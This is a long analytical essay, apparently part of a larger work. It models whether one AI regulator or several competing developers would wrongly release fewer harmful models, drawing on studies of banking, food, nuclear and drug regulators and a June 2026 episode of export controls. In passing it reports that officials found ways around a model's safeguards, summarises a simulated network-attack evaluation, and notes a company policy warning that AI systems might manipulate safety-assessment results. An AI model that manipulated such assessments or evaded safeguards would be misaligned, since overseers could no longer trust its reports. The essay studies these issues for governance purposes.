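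In a June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law, OpenAI argued that the government has advantages no private company can match: classified intelligence, expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computing facilities. Khan (2026), who reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, was less confident. An evaluator also needs access to the models, the newest testing methods and the kind of people the developers employ, and in Khan's view the government has none of these yet. It also lacks working arrangements for using classified information in a model evaluation, such as clearances and rules for sharing data between agencies.

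Khan slightly overstates the problem of access. Developers have already let the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate models before release, though they did so voluntarily. Khan's objection about methods is stronger. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure whether a system might escape human control or speed up its own development, and that under the blueprint CAISI would develop the measures with the companies it is meant to assess.

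The answer therefore probably differs by type of danger. An agency with access to secret intelligence on weapons or hacking could well judge those risks less noisily than a laboratory. Evidence about loss of control comes from the models themselves, so the laboratory has more of it, but neither has a settled method for judging that risk.

If noise comes only from having a limited number of independent observations, it falls with the square root of that number, so a regulator with a quarter of a developer's evidence has a noise of 2, twice the developer's. To match five developers, the regulator needs roughly 38% as much evidence as one of them has at a D of 2, 68% at a D of 3, and 81% at a D of 4. A small office could reach 38% by choosing its tests well, and could reduce its noise further by averaging the independent views of several commissioners. Reaching 81% on every new model would take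 something close to a laboratory's own testing programme.

Understaffing can also do harm without making the regulator's judgments noisier. OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under such a law, an understaffed office would miss some deadlines, leaving developers to decide on those releases without a completed government evaluation.

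### How much do existing regulators disagree?

No one has measured the noise in an AI regulator's judgments, and only a handful of studies have measured it well in anyone else's. The best ones have two officials judge the same thing.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses a rotation of bank examiners set by American law. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Because the schedule is fixed, a bank cannot choose the gentler examiner or put off the stricter one until its books look better. Both examiners use the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The data cover 1996 to 2010.

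Federal supervisors were much tougher than state supervisors. They issued 62% of the downgrades and only 45% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating moved up and down as the examiners alternated. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of its ratings over time.

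A difference like this is a bias of one office relative to another, but it works like noise for an applicant who does not know which office will handle the case. If each kind of examiner does half of the exams, a gap of a third of a standard deviation accounts for only about 3% of the variance in a bank's ratings. That figure doesn't include differences between individual examiners in the same kind of office. Agarwal and colleagues also found that state supervisors with less money and fewer skilled staff were more lenient, so a poorly funded AI regulator might lean towards release as well as being erratic.

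*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017) describes a randomised trial that shows how much individual inspectors can differ. Ho worked with the health department of Seattle and King County, which randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to peer review for over four months. Pairs of inspectors visited the same restaurant together, scored it separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time.

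The figure makes the inspectors look less consistent than they were. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) explains that the 60% is the share of inspections in which the pair cited major items of the health code differently, and an inspection covers many items. With ten independent items, a disagreement rate of only 9% on each would be enough to produce it. It could not be the rate for a single yes-or-no question, because two equally skilled inspectors who err independently disagree on such a question at most half the time. The inspectors often agreed about the risk and differed over which violation to write down.

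The programme also provides some evidence that training can reduce noise. In more than 28,000 inspections that staff later carried out alone, the peer-reviewed group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the control group, and its members appeared to differ less from one another, though they still differed considerably.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in its stakes, but the evidence is less clear. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), a study by the US Congress's audit office, compared the four regional offices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From 2000 to 2012, the western office recorded 153.6 minor violations per reactor, the midwestern 131.2, the northeastern 96.8 and the southeastern 57.1, according to CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results*. The western office had the fewest reactors and put in the fewest inspection hours, so extra effort does not explain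 its higher rate.

Reactors do not rotate between regions as banks do between examiners, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between plants. Many plants in the Southeast share an owner, for example, and may benefit from better maintenance. But the NRC's own follow-up in 2014 confirmed that its regions applied some of the guidance differently.

Serious violations varied much less from region to region. The NRC stressed this in its reply to Congress and attributed the greater consistency to deeper review. NRC (2013) described the disputed findings as "of very low safety significance". The Seattle inspectors also agreed more often on violations closely linked to illness. If this pattern held for AI, the regulator's noise would shrink as the harm became more severe, which would help it where its margin is smallest.

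These figures call for caution because serious violations are few, which makes differences between offices harder to detect, and because inspectors can only grade the problems they have found. A flaw that every office overlooked would not appear in the figures, and the worst danger in AI may be of that kind. All three studies measure how much officials disagree, which does not capture the errors they share. The model depends on how far officials' judgments are from the truth, compared with a developer's.

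### Two cyber models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government reacted very differently to two companies whose models were about equally good at hacking.

In April, Anthropic chose to withhold an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from general release. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department sent a letter blocking foreign access to the models, after officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so outsiders had to rely on second-hand accounts of its reasons. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check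 who was a foreign national, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government lifted the controls after what CyberScoop described as weeks of negotiation. Anthropic's added safeguards included a classifier, a program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming work.

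While the controls were still in force, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. The model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Yet Axios reported in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* that the release drew little political reaction, and that neither the White House nor OpenAI answered questions about the difference in reaction. Axios also mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order.

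It is tempting to read this as proof of favouritism, or of chaos. The pair of cases supports neither conclusion, because the regulator's estimates of the two models could differ for several reasons at once:

difference in estimates = (V₁ − V₂) + (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

The first bracket is the real difference between the models, the second is any difference in bias towards the two companies, and the third is noise. A single observed contrast is not enough to determine all three.

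Noise alone could easily explain the different treatment. If a regulator approves models of a certain kind with probability p, it treats two identical ones differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 27% if p is 0.16 and 50% if p is 0.5. A grudge against Anthropic would produce the same contrast, and a real difference in risk might too. CyberGym measures capabilities, but the reported worry about Anthropic's models was about their safeguards. OpenAI also presented its update as part of its work with security firms and researchers, while Anthropic offered its models to consumers as well as businesses.

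More cases would help to tell noise from bias, because noise would sometimes go against Anthropic and sometimes against OpenAI, while a biased regulator would keep ruling against the same company. If only noise separated otherwise equal models, five split decisions in a row against a company picked in advance would happen about 3% of the time. There was no such series to examine in June, because the use of export controls on AI models was, according to Mayer Brown, unprecedented. In the next case, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which does not fit a simple story of favouritism.

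Even a long series of such pairs would show only whether the government treated the companies alike. It could still be too lenient or too strict with all of them. Checking that would require knowing which models were in fact harmful, and if the government keeps a model off the market, nobody may ever learn whether it was.

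## How biased can the regulator be before it does worse?

A regulator as skilled as a single developer can overrate every system by up to 1.20 units of a developer's noise before it does worse than five developers on systems with a D of 1. At a D of 4, the limit is only 0.40. A regulator that is too strict makes fewer wrong releases than an unbiased one, but it blocks more good systems.

### The break-even bias

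Give the regulator the same noise as one developer and add a bias b to all its estimates, while the developers stay unbiased. A system with a true value of −D then gets the estimate −D + b + e, which is above zero if the error e is larger than D − b. The chance of a wrong release is therefore

1 − Φ(D − b).

A regulator with a bias of 1 judges a system with a D of 3 as an unbiased one judges a system with a D of 2. The break-even bias, b*, makes this chance equal to that of the N developers:

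b* = D − Φ⁻¹(Φ(D)^N).

For five developers and a D of 2, the second term is 1.23, as in the calculation for noise, so b* is 0.77.

| Depth of harm | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 2.86 |
| D = 2 | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| D = 3 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| D = 4 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The first figure is close to 1.16, the average amount by which the highest of five estimates exceeds the truth. The most optimistic of five developers behaves roughly like a single judge with that bias, except that the highest estimate varies less from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. Deeply harmful systems get released only when an estimate is far too high, which is more likely for the regulator at the same bias because its estimates vary more. As D grows, it therefore takes less bias for the regulator to do worse than the developers.

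Far out on the bell curve, a bias of b multiplies the chance of a wrong release by about e^(bD). Setting that equal to N gives

b* ≈ ln N / D,

which is 0.54 for five developers at a D of 3 and 0.40 at a D of 4, almost the exact values.

The same bias increases a regulator's wrong releases by a larger factor as D rises. With a bias of 0.5, a regulator makes 1.9 times as many wrong releases as an unbiased one at a D of 1 and 7.3 times as many at a D of 4. Its rate of wrong releases is much lower than that of five developers at a D of 1 (31% against 58%), slightly lower at a D of 3 (0.62% against 0.67%) and higher at a D of 4 (0.023% against 0.016%).

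Noise alone never pushes a regulator's rate of wrong releases above 50%, but bias can. A regulator with a bias of 2 releases 84% of systems with a D of 1.

The tight limits at large depths again depend on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. If everyone's errors instead follow the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution, a given bias multiplies the risk by the same factor at every large depth, and the break-even bias against five developers settles at about 1.14.

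### Better evidence does not remove bias

Averaging four independent assessments halves a regulator's noise but doesn't change its bias. For a regulator with a bias of 1, this cuts the chance of wrongly releasing a system with a D of 2 from 16% to 2.3%. But if the system has a D of 0.5, the chance rises from 69% to 84%. The regulator's estimates for that system center on +0.5, which has the wrong sign, so reducing the noise makes more of them positive.

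Better evidence can reverse the comparison. With a D of 2 and a bias of 0.5, the regulator wrongly releases the system 6.7% of the time, against 11% for five developers. If everyone gathers four times as much evidence, the noise halves, so D becomes 4 and the bias becomes 1 when measured in units of the new noise. The regulator then errs 0.13% of the time and the five developers 0.016%. Both arrangements are much safer than before, but the regulator now errs more than eight times as often as the developers. As testing improves, a regulator's bias matters more relative to its noise.

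Safety tests can also be biased. Kaur compared the prompts in two common safety benchmarks with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. A model that misbehaves only on requests unlike those in the test will pass, however many prompts the test contains. Kaur's sample covers ordinary use, so it does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. A developer that relies on the same benchmark as the regulator will miss the same failures, so the test's bias does not put the regulator at a disadvantage to that developer.

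### The developers' own tilt

The comparison therefore depends on how biased the regulator is relative to the developers, who have commercial reasons to see a product as safe. Suppose those reasons raise every developer's estimate by t. The developers then make a wrong release with probability 1 − Φ(D − t)^N, and the regulator's break-even bias becomes

b* = D − Φ⁻¹(Φ(D − t)^N).

For a D of 2, a shared tilt of 0.5 changes the figures as follows.

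| D = 2 | 5 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong releases without a tilt | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| Wrong releases with a tilt of 0.5 | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Break-even bias without a tilt | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Break-even bias with a tilt of 0.5 | 1.45 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

A regulator as optimistic as the average developer, with a bias of 0.5, makes a wrong release 6.7% of the time, compared with 29% for the five developers together. The regulator would do worse than they do only if its bias were nearly one unit higher than the average developer's.

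That seems unlikely in general. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether AI could have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Carpenter and Ezell expect an approval regulator to set a higher bar than the company does, which gives the company a reason to test more. They base this on economic models of approval and on experience with medicines, and nobody has measured it for AI.

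They are less confident that the regulator would know what to test for. Drug reviewers know where to look for most harms, such as liver damage, and have statistics on how often they occur. For the most capable AI systems, nobody has a list of the possible harms, let alone their probabilities. A reviewer that counts only the harms it can measure treats the others as zero, which biases it towards release.

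### What excessive caution costs

A regulator with a bias of −1, against release, wrongly releases a system with a D of 1 2.3% of the time, compared with 16% for an unbiased regulator. But the biased regulator also blocks half of the systems worth +1 and 69% of those worth +0.5.

Averaged over the same bell curve of true values as before, a regulator with a developer's noise has a payoff of

e^(−b²/4) / (2√π).

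Because b enters only as a square, leniency and caution of the same size reduce the regulator's overall payoff equally. Its payoff falls to 0.21, the payoff with five naive developers, at a bias of about 1.08 in either direction, and to 0.09, the payoff with twenty developers, at about 2.14.

The losses have different causes, though.

| | No bias | Bias of 1.08 towards release | Bias of 1.08 against release |
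|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost through wrong releases | 0.058 | 0.179 | 0.009 |
| Value lost through wrong blocks | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.179 |

The cautious regulator ties with the five developers only if harm and benefit count equally. If harm counts more, the regulator does better. Once harm counts about 2.4 times as much as benefit, it also does better than an unbiased regulator that releases everything with an estimate above zero. A bias against release can therefore be the right policy, even if the regulator adopted it for bad reasons.

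### How high should the bar be?

The right amount of caution follows from how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose each kind of mistake has a fixed cost, and a wrong release costs L times as much as a wrong block. If P is the probability that a system is harmful, releasing it has an expected cost of P × L and blocking it one of 1 − P. Release is the better choice if

P < 1/(1 + L).

The rule is standard. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses it to approve factory processes. Kaur applies it to AI using odds, and in that version a developer releases a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L.

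The rule can also be reversed to find the loss ratio that would justify a given standard of proof. The third column below shows how high a regulator's estimate must be to meet that standard, if its estimates are as noisy as a developer's and true values follow the bell curve used above. The last column shows how often that regulator would block a clearly good system, one worth +2.

| Required confidence that a system is safe | Loss ratio L | Lowest acceptable estimate | Good systems blocked (value +2) |
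|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 1.81 | 43% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.33 | 63% |
| 99% | 99 | 3.29 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 4.37 | 99% |

Anyone who demands 99% confidence that a model is safe therefore treats a wrong release as about a hundred times as bad as a wrong block. That ratio may be far too low for a catastrophe. But with evidence this noisy, the standard comes close to a ban, and only better evidence can reduce the wrong blocks it causes. These are mainly borderline cases. In a simulation of factory approvals, *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) found that a higher loss ratio reduced wrong acceptances and increased wrong rejections, especially for processes near the threshold.

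A regulator that knows its bias can correct for it by raising the estimate it requires by the same amount. If it overrates every system by 0.5 and wants 95% confidence, it should require an estimate of 2.83 instead of 2.33. It will then make the same decisions as an unbiased regulator.

A regulator that doesn't know its bias may correct for it by the wrong amount. If it assumes a bias of 1 when it has none, it will block half of all systems worth +1. To measure its bias, it would have to compare its estimates with the systems' actual values, which it never learns for the systems it blocks.

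Approved systems are a misleading sample too. With the same bell curve of true values, the systems that an unbiased regulator approves have an average estimate of 1.13 and an average true value of 0.56. This gap arises because the regulator is more likely to approve a system it happens to overrate. An auditor who looked only at approvals would wrongly conclude that the regulator was biased by more than half a unit.

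Even if every true value became known, a bias of 0.5 would be two standard errors from zero only after 16 decisions. A regulator of the most capable AI models might take years to make that many, and the bias would affect all of them.

### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture means that companies gain control over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Captured officials can be strict with new companies, though people usually fear that they will be lenient. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, did not approve a single new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The established airlines had captured the board and used it to keep competitors out.

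A captured AI regulator could likewise lean towards release for established companies and against it for newcomers, and these two biases do not cancel out. Suppose the regulator has a bias of +0.5 for half of its applicants and −0.5 for the rest. At a D of 2, it wrongly releases 6.7% of the favoured applicants' systems and 0.6% of the others', an average of 3.7%, compared with 2.3% for a regulator without favourites. The newcomers' error rate starts at only 2.3%, so it cannot fall far enough to offset the 4.4-point rise for established companies.

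In 2026 the argument about capture was about who should design the regulator. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejected President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but argued against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that governments use their AI rules to compete with one another, and that companies exploit this competition and sometimes try to capture the rules.

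These are reasons to expect a bias, but they don't show how large it would be. The break-even figures suggest that a captured regulator would keep most of its advantage if it came to see AI as the average developer does, but would lose it if each applicant could shop around for a favourable judgment.

That could happen under Anthropic's leaked draft bill. According to Stanciuc, a developer could pay the evaluators who check its models, provided the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If a developer could consult five equally skilled, independent evaluators and hire the most favourable one, the chance of a wrong release would be the same as with five developers each deciding alone, so the unilateralist's curse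 would arise within a single application.

A law can also be biased towards release, even if the officials who apply it are not. Under the same draft, a court could block a system only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a system escaping its developer's control. Net harm below those thresholds would not be enough. In the model, blocking only systems with an estimate below −1 is equivalent to a bias of 1 towards release.

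### Deadlines

The most thorough evidence of a regulator leaning towards release comes from medicines. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and in return set deadlines for its reviews. Today the deadlines are six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in March 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems.

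The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

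A follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), compared the years before and after the deadlines came in. It found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines and that these last-minute approvals again had more safety problems. The suggested reason is that everyone notices at once when an agency misses a deadline, and its budget may suffer, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

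FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the 2012 analysis contains clear data errors and omits obvious confounding factors. After cleaning the data and adding plausible controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. They had an interest in defending their agency, but their objection carries weight because Carpenter had already conceded errors in the earlier study.

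In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied informal deadlines, such as the end of the year. December accounted for 15% of American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016, and for 21% in a sample from the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea. An even spread would give about 8%. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs.

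The extra adverse effects among drugs approved in December seem to come from the FDA's review, not from companies timing their riskier applications for a hurried month. Cohen and colleagues worked out when the FDA would have decided on each drug if it had kept to its schedule. Drugs actually approved in December had more adverse effects than others, but drugs due in December did not. Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure because popular drugs attract more of them, but the pattern remained in the American data after controls for how widely people used each drug.

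Even at face value, the 2008 figures suggest that deadline pressure has a smaller effect than the unilateralist's curse. It would roughly triple the rate of bad approvals, while going from one decider to five developers multiplies wrong releases by almost five when D is 2 or more. The comparison is loose, since a drug with a severe warning may still do more good than harm.

An AI regulator could face tighter time limits than the FDA's, since the voluntary American framework allows at most 30 days. For medicines, Carpenter recommended a more flexible timetable and stable growth in the FDA's resources (Harvard News Office, 2008).

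### Political pressure

Political pressure can make a regulator more lenient or more strict. A government that fears falling behind a rival power in military AI may want its regulator to approve models quickly, but it can also use its powers against a company it dislikes. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. If officials were lenient with some companies and punished others, their bias would be split like a captured regulator's, and they would allow more wrong releases overall than even-handed officials would.

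Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, attribute some of the trouble to the government applying statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes and industries. They want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. The June export controls on Anthropic's models fit their description. An export-control official asks whether foreigners might gain access to something dangerous, not whether releasing it would do more harm than good. If the official's answer is used to decide whether to release a model, the decision can be biased even when the answer is perfectly accurate.

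### Blame for visible mistakes

The best-known argument that a regulator will be biased against release is that it gets more blame for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful. If the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can name some of the people who died. People also die when it fails to approve a good one, but nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved, so FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center also argues that fear of blame for approved products has made the agency too cautious.

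Both cite *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an attempt to measure that caution. Clinical trials usually use a threshold that gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated what the threshold should be for drugs against 25 leading causes of death. They set the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death counts as 1. The harm of rejecting an effective drug was the severity of the disease on the same scale, which they took from American data on deaths and disability. They then chose the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm, assuming a drug has a 50% chance of working.

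The table shows four of the diseases. The last column puts the results in the terms used here by subtracting the usual threshold of 1.96 standard deviations from the best threshold. A negative number means the usual threshold is too strict.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing for a useless drug | Best threshold | Bias of the usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 0.59 | −1.37 |
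| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 0.97 | −0.99 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 1.85 | −0.12 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2.25 | +0.29 |

The usual threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives threshold ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

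Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation supports the blame argument less than FEE and the Mercatus Center suggest. It concerns one statistical convention, not the FDA's decisions as a whole, and it assumes the same harm from side effects for every drug. Fear of blame would not explain why the threshold is too lax for some diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the customary error rates came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. The bias they found arises from applying one standard to cases with very different stakes, and an AI regulator with a single standard for every model would have the same problem.

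Cohen and colleagues also describe incentives to approve drugs, which run counter to the blame argument. Companies and patients protest at once when an agency rejects a drug, while the harm from a bad approval usually appears years later. People judge agencies by how many drugs they approve, and nobody can observe the harm that a rejection prevented. The two accounts are compatible if the FDA's usual standard is strict and hurried reviewers fall short of it. In that case, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, a hurried review could bring the agency closer to the right standard.

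For an AI regulator, the direction of the bias may therefore depend on how quickly a harm appears and how easily people can trace it. After a cyberattack with a newly approved model, the public would know within days whom to blame, so officials would have a strong reason to be strict about hacking. Such caution can stall approvals for a long time, as it did in American reactor licensing. A harm that builds up over years, across many models and companies, would not threaten any particular official's career, so a regulator would be more likely to approve models that contribute to it.

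## Are developers' judgments really independent?

Developers' judgments are not independent. AI companies use many of the same tests, hire people from one another and have access to AI systems that make similar mistakes, so their judgments tend to go wrong together. This lowers the chance that at least one of them wrongly releases a dangerous system. For five developers and a system with a D of 1, that chance is 58% if their errors are independent and 41% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a D of 3, the correlation makes little difference. Companies also apply different rules to the same danger, which gives the most permissive company more influence over what is released.

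### A shared error and a private one

The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how far two developers' errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The simplest model of it splits each developer's error into two parts:

e_i = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · u_i.

The part c is the same for every developer and might come from a flaw in a test they all use. The part u_i is specific to developer i. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights keep the standard deviation of each developer's total noise at 1.

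A shared error moves all the estimates up or down by the same amount, so it cannot pull the highest one away from the rest. Only the private errors do that. The average overshoot of the highest estimate is therefore

√(1 − ρ) · m_N,

where m_N is the overshoot for independent developers. For five developers it falls from 1.16 to 0.82 at a correlation of 0.5.

To find the chance of a wrong release, suppose first that c is known. Developer i then holds back if the private error u_i is below (D − √ρ · c)/√(1 − ρ). The private errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply as before, and averaging over all possible values of c gives

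1 − ∫ Φ((D − √ρ · c)/√(1 − ρ))^N φ(c) dc.

The table applies this to five developers.

| Depth of harm | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 58% | 41% | 30% | 16% |
| D = 2 | 11% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| D = 3 | 0.67% | 0.61% | 0.44% | 0.13% |

If developers' judgments have a correlation of 1, five developers make as many wrong releases as one. A partial correlation reduces wrong releases less when the harm is deep. At a correlation of 0.5, five developers make as many wrong releases as 3.1 independent ones when D is 1, and as many as 4.5 when D is 3.

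Very large errors are rarely shared, even when developers' judgments are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and one developer overrates a system by 3 units. A second developer will overrate it by 1.5 units on average, and has only about a 4% chance of overrating it by 3 or more. Most very large errors are therefore made by only one developer, which is enough for a catastrophic release.

Correlation between developers' judgments narrows the regulator's margin. When the regulator is compared with five developers, a correlation of 0.5 lowers its break-even bias from 1.20 to 0.78 at a D of 1, but only from 0.53 to 0.49 at a D of 3. At a D of 1, there is no break-even noise when judgments are independent, but there is one at 4.6 with this correlation. At a D of 3, the break-even noise barely changes, from 1.21 to 1.20.

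Correlation has a larger effect on wrong blocks. With a correlation of 0.5, five developers keep a system worth +1 off the market in 1.5% of cases, roughly 150 times as often as independent developers would, because the same bad luck can discourage all of them. That is still far below the 16% for a single decider, but the developers' advantage is much smaller than when their judgments are independent.

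### Blind spots

The bell curve may be the wrong shape for shared errors. Suppose 1% of dangerous systems are dangerous in a way nobody tests for, so that every developer judges them safe, and that errors are otherwise independent. At a D of 3, a single decider with the same blind spot then makes a wrong release 1.1% of the time, and five developers 1.7%. Both rates are far higher than without the blind spot, but the five developers' rate is now only 1.5 times the single decider's, down from five times.

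A single decider keeps most of its advantage on severe harms if developers share moderate errors, as in the one-factor model, but neither arrangement gives much protection if all developers miss the same thing completely.

The classic test of an independence assumption comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the majority's output. This works only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from a single specification. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random tests.

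Each version was very reliable. None failed more than 1% of the tests, and six never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed. Some inputs were harder to handle, and programmers who had never met made mistakes on the same ones.

The experiment is usually cited as a warning against trusting votes, and it is a serious one. With AI releases, however, a single failure is enough to do harm, so the relevant count is the number of tests in which at least one version failed. That happened in about 16,500 of the million tests, compared with about 18,800 expected if the versions had failed independently. The correlation greatly increased joint failures but lowered the chance of at least one failure by only about an eighth. This matches the pattern in the model at a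 D of 3. But writing student programs to a precise specification is very different from judging whether to release an AI system, and nobody has measured the correlation between developers' release judgments.

### Shared tests, staff and machines

Developers get some of their evidence from the same source. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute described testing Anthropic's model on separate hacking puzzles and on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, in three of ten attempts. The institute later ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through the same simulation.

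Two developers that rely on these results share the weaknesses of the tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. If the simulation exaggerates the danger, it does so for both developers. A good shared test still helps by making every developer's estimate less noisy, but it also makes their remaining errors more alike.

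Developers' forecasts can also be wrong at the same time. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, so anyone who had planned around either estimate would have underestimated both models.

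People carry judgments from one company to another. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, when the company held back its GPT-2 text generator for fear of misuse, and he later co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. But some of those who moved had disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Such departures spread common methods but also sort the cautious and the less cautious into different companies, so they could make the companies' judgments either more or less correlated.

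AI systems may be the strongest source of shared error as companies hand more of the assessment to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates a stage when AI systems do much of the research and analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and calls for very high standards of evidence then because the systems might manipulate the results.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar the errors of different companies' models are. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions about world events with known outcomes. The error was the stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives a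 typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The figure of 0.77 overstates how much the models think alike, because a surprising outcome makes everyone who forecast it wrong in the same direction. If events were coin tosses and two forecasters independently scattered their guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors measured the same way would have a correlation of 0.86. The comparison with humans is also loose, since the human range comes from other research and not from these questions.

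All three models in the study overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their mean squared errors were about twice that of the human forecasting community on the same questions (0.16 to 0.18, against 0.084), so unpredictable events alone cannot explain their errors. Consulting a second company's model would have corrected few of these errors.

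Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters began copying the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. Across five subject areas, the pattern of human errors from before ChatGPT already correlated with the models' pattern at 0.87. Five data points are weak evidence, but the resemblance would make sense if the models had learned their biases from human writing. If so, replacing an AI judge with a human one would remove only part of the shared error.

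### Different rules for the same danger

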